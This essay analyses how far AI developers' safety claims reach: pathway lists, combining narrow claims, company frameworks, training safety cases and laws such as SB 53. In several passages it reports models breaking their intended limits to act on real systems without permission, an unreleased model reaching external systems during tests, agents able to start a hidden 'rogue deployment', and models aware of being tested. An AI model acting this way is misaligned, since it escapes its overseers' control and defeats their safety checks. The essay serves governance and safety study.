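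Jackson and colleagues call this approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper, which cites no trial in which the approach found pathways that other methods had missed. The approach gives assessors better questions, but as with the water pipe, that doesn't make their answers complete, and there are far more possible answers for an AI system than for a pipe.

### When a list is good enough

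Defenders of the broad claim can reply that no industry waits for a complete list of hazards. Airlines fly even though engineers may have missed some, because the risk from any they missed appears to be small. An AI developer likewise needs to show only that the unlisted pathways add little to the total risk.

Some safeguards also work against pathways that nobody has listed. Narrow permissions, gradual rollout of updates and staff who can shut the model down quickly may limit damage even when nobody predicted its cause. The developer then needs a good list of the ways these safeguards could fail, which is probably shorter than a list of every way the model could do harm.

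This reply is right in principle, but a developer would need evidence that the list is good enough, such as agreement between independent teams. Suppose one team finds 20 pathways and another finds 15, of which 12 are on both lists. The first team's list then contains 80% of the pathways the second team found. If it also contains about 80% of all the pathways, there are about 25 in total. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. If only 5 pathways were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 60, and half of them would be missing.

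Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every pathway is about equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful here. AI safety researchers read many of the same papers, and both teams are likely to miss the subtle pathways, so the true number missing is probably higher than the estimate. Two teams that brainstorm with the same AI model would be even less independent. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing that a list is incomplete than for showing that it is complete.

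Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence in a risk estimate should rise when models built on different assumptions agree, and that any disagreement shows which assumptions matter. Comparing DeepMind's list with its reviewers' list is not a fair test of agreement, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's list first.

Real incidents could provide another kind of evidence if they keep falling into categories already listed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control. In each, a model broke through its intended limits and acted on real systems without specific permission.

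Three incidents are too few to show much. Even if they were a random sample and all fit the listed categories, as many as 63% of such incidents could fall outside the list (at 95% confidence). Lowering that figure to 10% would take about 30 incidents without an exception, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300. The categories also have to be specific. Almost any accident fits under "loss of control", so a developer who used such a broad category would never learn that the list was incomplete.

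Known incidents aren't a random sample. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress notes that the earliest of the company's incidents went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An unexpected kind of incident may be especially likely to escape notice, because nobody has built a monitor for it.

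Minor incidents may also follow different routes from severe ones. Anthropic judged that its models' actions were misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given. An incident that followed an unlisted pathway would be more informative than another that followed a listed one. According to thezvi, the events at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, may be an example, because most of the harm was incidental to what the model was trying to do. Anthropic's threat model concentrates on harm that a model intends. Anthropic could correctly answer that none of this was a catastrophe, but the events are a reason to re-examine whether incidental harm could become one.

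A developer could also answer the held-out objection directly. Once the safeguards are final, people who didn't help design them would invent new pathways, and the developer would measure how many the safeguards stopped. Stopping 19 out of 20 would be evidence of how well the safeguards work against unlisted pathways, although the inventors might share the designers' blind spots. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic appears to have published such a test for its whole list.

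Any such result would also go out of date, because a new ability can open a pathway that was impossible for the previous model. A list that two teams agree is nearly complete in March could be far from complete for a model released in June.

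## What decisions a narrow claim can support

Someone still has to decide in June whether to release that model, using whatever list of pathways exists by then. Suppose the developer has a sound argument that the model is unlikely to cause severe harm by scheming. That argument alone can't justify the release, which also exposes people to misuse and mistakes, but it can settle some smaller decisions.

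A narrow claim can most easily settle a decision not to release a model. If a developer can't show that harm from scheming is unlikely, that is reason enough to withhold the model, however good the results on misuse are. Releasing it would require evidence about the other risks too, so showing that harm from scheming is unlikely would not be enough.

A narrow claim can also justify a decision that affects only one pathway. Suppose a company wants to drop a check whose only purpose is to catch deliberate sabotage by its coding agent. If the check does nothing else, the company needs only a claim about sabotage. In practice, the check probably catches some honest mistakes too, so the company should find out whether it does before dropping it.

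An argument made for one version of a model may still cover most of what matters about a later version. Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is more capable in a way that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. DeepMind compares it with the last version that had a full assessment, which may be several versions back. Otherwise, several small improvements could add up without a new assessment because each looked too minor to check.

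### Pathways add up, but conditions narrow

Releasing a model takes several narrow claims, and they have to fit together. Suppose a developer has three true claims about the same model:

| Pathway | Conditions under which the claim holds |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Internal use, with human review of all the model's work |
| Misuse | Public access through the developer's website, with filters running |
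| Mistakes | An agent that can edit one codebase and has no internet access |

Together, the three claims don't support any deployment, though a summary for the board might show a tick for each. No deployment satisfies all three sets of conditions, because nobody can review all the work the model does for the public, and the claim about misuse doesn't cover internal use.

Each narrow claim covers some pathways to a harm under certain conditions. Several such claims support a deployment only if together they cover every pathway and the deployment meets the conditions of every claim. Adding a claim can cover more pathways, but its conditions can also rule out deployments. If three teams each narrow a claim until the evidence supports it, the company may therefore be unable to use the combined claims to support any deployment.

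The remedy is to choose the deployment first and give every team the same description of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask which decision a safety case is meant to support and how the case fits with the company's other safety cases. Someone also has to add up the risks, since the total can be unacceptable even when each risk is acceptable, and someone needs the authority to act on that total.

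### The categories in DeepMind's framework

AI companies mostly combine their narrow claims through a safety framework, which is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks. The framework divides risk into categories and sets capability thresholds for each. A company could then argue in a safety case that its model is below every threshold, but Buhl and colleagues think the case must also explain why a model that satisfies the framework is safe enough. That requires some reason to think the categories cover the important risks.

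Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, the one its reviewers used, had three categories: misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The research category covered AI that greatly speeds up or automates AI development. None of the three covered the mistakes, combinations and structural risks described earlier.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July. One of its two broad categories is misuse, which includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other combines machine-learning research with misalignment.

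The change closes part of the gap. The framework now lists misalignment, misuse and structural risks as ways that AI research ability could lead to severe harm. When a model reaches a threshold in the combined category, the assessment of its remaining risk can cover both misuse and misalignment. Mistakes still have no category. Google's other safety practices are meant to deal with risks outside the framework, so somebody may be responsible for handling an engineer's error, but the framework doesn't specify who.

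Some combinations of threats still fall between the categories. Google judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with employees who misuse a model that has reached a misuse threshold. That may be right when the employee is the only threat, but the judgment would need to be reconsidered if the model had also reached the threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which is in the other category.

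The framework doesn't describe a step for judging the total risk. It limits its safeguards to those needed to make the risk acceptable "relative just to the specific" threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, asks for more detail on how the company will assess and communicate a model's overall risk. It also criticises the governance section for not identifying who can block a deployment or how the company resolves internal disagreements. Both governance gaps matter because a team responsible for one category may have no way to object to the total risk.

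A claim that a model's risk is "acceptable" may also cover only the risk the model adds. When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may take account of what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, one more release may add little risk. Suppose existing models create a 4% chance of a severe cyberattack over the next year, and a new model would raise it to 4.1%. The developer can truthfully claim that its release adds only 0.1 percentage points, but a government deciding whether to restrict all such models needs the 4.1% figure. If five developers have similar models, each can cite the other four to argue that its own adds little risk.

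### Training, internal use and public release

A claim too narrow for a public release may be enough for a more limited decision. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI organises its safeguards by stage. During research, it contains models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from other systems. During internal deployment, it tests the models' alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it also has to protect against misuse by large numbers of people.

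DeepMind's framework has different requirements for each stage too:

| Threshold the model has reached | To continue development | To use it internally | To release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Misuse | Adequate security | Adequate security | Adequate security and an acceptable remaining risk of misuse |
| Machine-learning research, or stealth and situational awareness | Adequate security | Adequate security and, for high-risk uses, an acceptable remaining risk | Adequate security and an acceptable remaining risk |

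"Security" here means protecting the model from theft and tampering. High-risk internal uses include building the company's security systems and automating AI research. For stealth and situational awareness, Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

The misuse row makes sense because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. Until its release, the main concern is that someone might steal it. The first column is harder to defend, because it doesn't require a judgement about misalignment before training continues. Omitting that judgement would be reasonable if a model in training couldn't affect anything outside the laboratory.

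In August 2026, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. A claim about the safety of a finished product would not have covered this incident.

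On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. So a company could follow the guidelines without having a safety case in the usual sense.

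The Chinese news summary *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the main requirements:

- The documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.
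- If a new problem might invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI was still putting these into practice when it published them.

A safety claim about training can reasonably leave out misuse by customers, since there are no customers yet. But the model changes throughout the run, so a test result from the first week may not apply in the fourth. The argument therefore has to rely more on containment and monitoring than on the model's inability to do harm. The guidelines call for monitors that reliably catch *known* kinds of misalignment, so containment has to cover the rest.

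The vetoes suit narrow claims, because one reviewer with a serious doubt about one pathway can stop the run. They don't ensure that anyone has looked for pathways that fall between the reviewers' areas. Whoever writes the dissenting report is best placed to do this, but only if the company tells that person to look beyond the argument as written.

Release can also happen in stages. In September 2026, Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a limited release instead of a public one, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes a trusted-access programme among the safeguards and assesses each category of risk separately.

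DeepMind's reviewers judge how rigorous a safety argument has to be by how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how well someone could control the situation. Compared with a public release, restricting access to vetted users reduces exposure and should make the situation easier to control, since the developer knows who the users are and can cut them off, but it doesn't make the worst outcome less severe. A claim about misuse by vetted users could therefore support a restricted release and still be useless for a public one.

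### Assessing a company instead of a model

Even a full set of claims about one model can miss risks that arise from how a company uses several models together. For example, an argument about a coding agent may rely on a second model to monitor it, but if the second model's safety case covers only its use as a chatbot, no one has argued that it works as a monitor.

METR (2025) planned to deal with this by assessing each company as a whole and combining the results into industry assessments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) announces the first of these, the Frontier Risk Report. METR studied the capabilities, alignment and monitoring of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using non-public information from the companies, such as how they used the models. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal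 "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing.

This is also a narrow claim, even though it covers four companies. It is about agents inside AI companies, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether customers will misuse a model. The word "minimal" limits it further, because starting a small rogue deployment is much easier than keeping a large one running or using it to cause a catastrophe. Without a separate argument for those further steps, a headline that AI agents "could cause a catastrophe" would be too broad, just as a reassuring headline can be.

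The finding is a good reason for a company to improve its monitoring or restrict what its agents can do. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model next week, because METR does its assessment periodically and may not have included the new model. A developer making that decision needs an argument about the model and an up-to-date account of the company.

### Which risks the law covers

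Developers aren't entirely free to choose the scope of their claims, because some laws now require them to assess particular risks. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

The Code requires signatories to assess four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They then send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. The report must justify accepting the risks and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

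The developer has to decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. DeepMind's framework doesn't describe the second step. An argument about scheming could form part of the loss-of-control section, but it wouldn't be enough to complete the report. METR (2025) summarises one framework that uses the Code's approach, in which the company compares its results with set risk tiers, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

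California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve the model doing at least one of these things:

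- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law's list again leaves out mistakes. If an engineer gave an agent the wrong permissions and it caused a $2 billion outage, the damage would be large enough to qualify, but the incident probably wouldn't fit any item on the list. A company could therefore assess every risk the law defines as catastrophic without considering an accident like CrowdStrike's.

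OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and the document shows how the scope of a law can shape what a company writes. The framework's risk process applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It applies to internal models only in some cases, and then only to the risk that they will get around oversight. TensorFeed, a technology site, describes this framework as the legally enforceable part of OpenAI's safety commitments. The company's older Preparedness Framework goes further. "We comply with the law" is therefore also a narrow claim.

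New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Could an overbroad headline be illegal?

SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. For large developers, the penalty can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. How a court would apply this to an overbroad safety claim is not settled, so the analysis that follows is an interpretation.

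A headline such as "this model could not cause severe harm" could plausibly be misleading if the argument behind it covers only scheming. The headline implies that the model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which is one of the risks the law lists, and the developer has given no support for that. A customer or official who learned this might well act differently, which would help show that the error was material.

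Much would depend on what the developer knew and on what it published beside the headline. Consider three developers that use the same sentence:

- The first prints it in a research diagram, and limits the claim to scheming in the caption and the abstract.
- The second puts it on a product page without having studied misuse.
- The third puts it on a product page after its own tests showed that the model helps people make weapons.

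The first developer has the best defence. DeepMind's paper is close to this case, and DeepMind could add that the paper's first version appeared before the law took effect. The third developer could hardly claim good faith.

In the second, difficult case, the developer may sincerely believe that the model is harmless, but the exception requires the statement to be reasonable too. Saying "could not" seems unreasonable if the developer never checked, even if confirmation bias led them to say it.

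The rule could also give developers more reason to be vague, because a detailed safety case gives the attorney general more sentences to examine. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but those summaries can still be vague.

### A share prospectus and a risk report

The same company can also make very different statements about risk to different readers. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). About 80 of the 261 pages in the main body cover risks to investors, and 48 cover the business. A month earlier, Anthropic had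 rated the misalignment risk from its models "low".

These statements can both be true, because they have different scopes:

| | Prospectus | August risk report, misalignment section |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Advanced AI, including models that don't exist yet | Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
| Pathways | Any | Misalignment |
| Strength | "Could pose" | "Low" |
| Decision | Whether to buy shares | Whether the risk from these models is acceptable |

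"Could pose" doesn't specify a probability, so even a very small risk of extinction would make the warning true. The risk from one model can also be low while the risk from a long series of models is high. The prospectus describes Anthropic's releases as a "continuous and overlapping cadence". Suppose the company released four models a year for ten years, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. Real risks would change as the models did, but the example shows why an investor in the company's future might need a warning that a report on two models doesn't include.

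The writers also have different incentives. Investors can sue a company that hides an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of in the prospectus. A developer writing a risk report usually hopes to keep using or selling the model. The warning in the prospectus is therefore weak evidence that today's models are dangerous, and the rating in the risk report is weak evidence that future models will be safe.

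The two documents would conflict if they relied on incompatible views of the same evidence. The prospectus calls models' possible awareness of Anthropic's tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and adds that the company may not discover an unexpected ability until after a model has caused a serious incident. Both problems affect the tests Anthropic uses to rate its current models. The documents are consistent if the "low" rating already allows for these problems, but if Anthropic relied on good test results without allowing for them, the prospectus gives readers a reason to doubt the rating. California's attorney general could make the same comparison to find out what a company believed when it published a safety claim.
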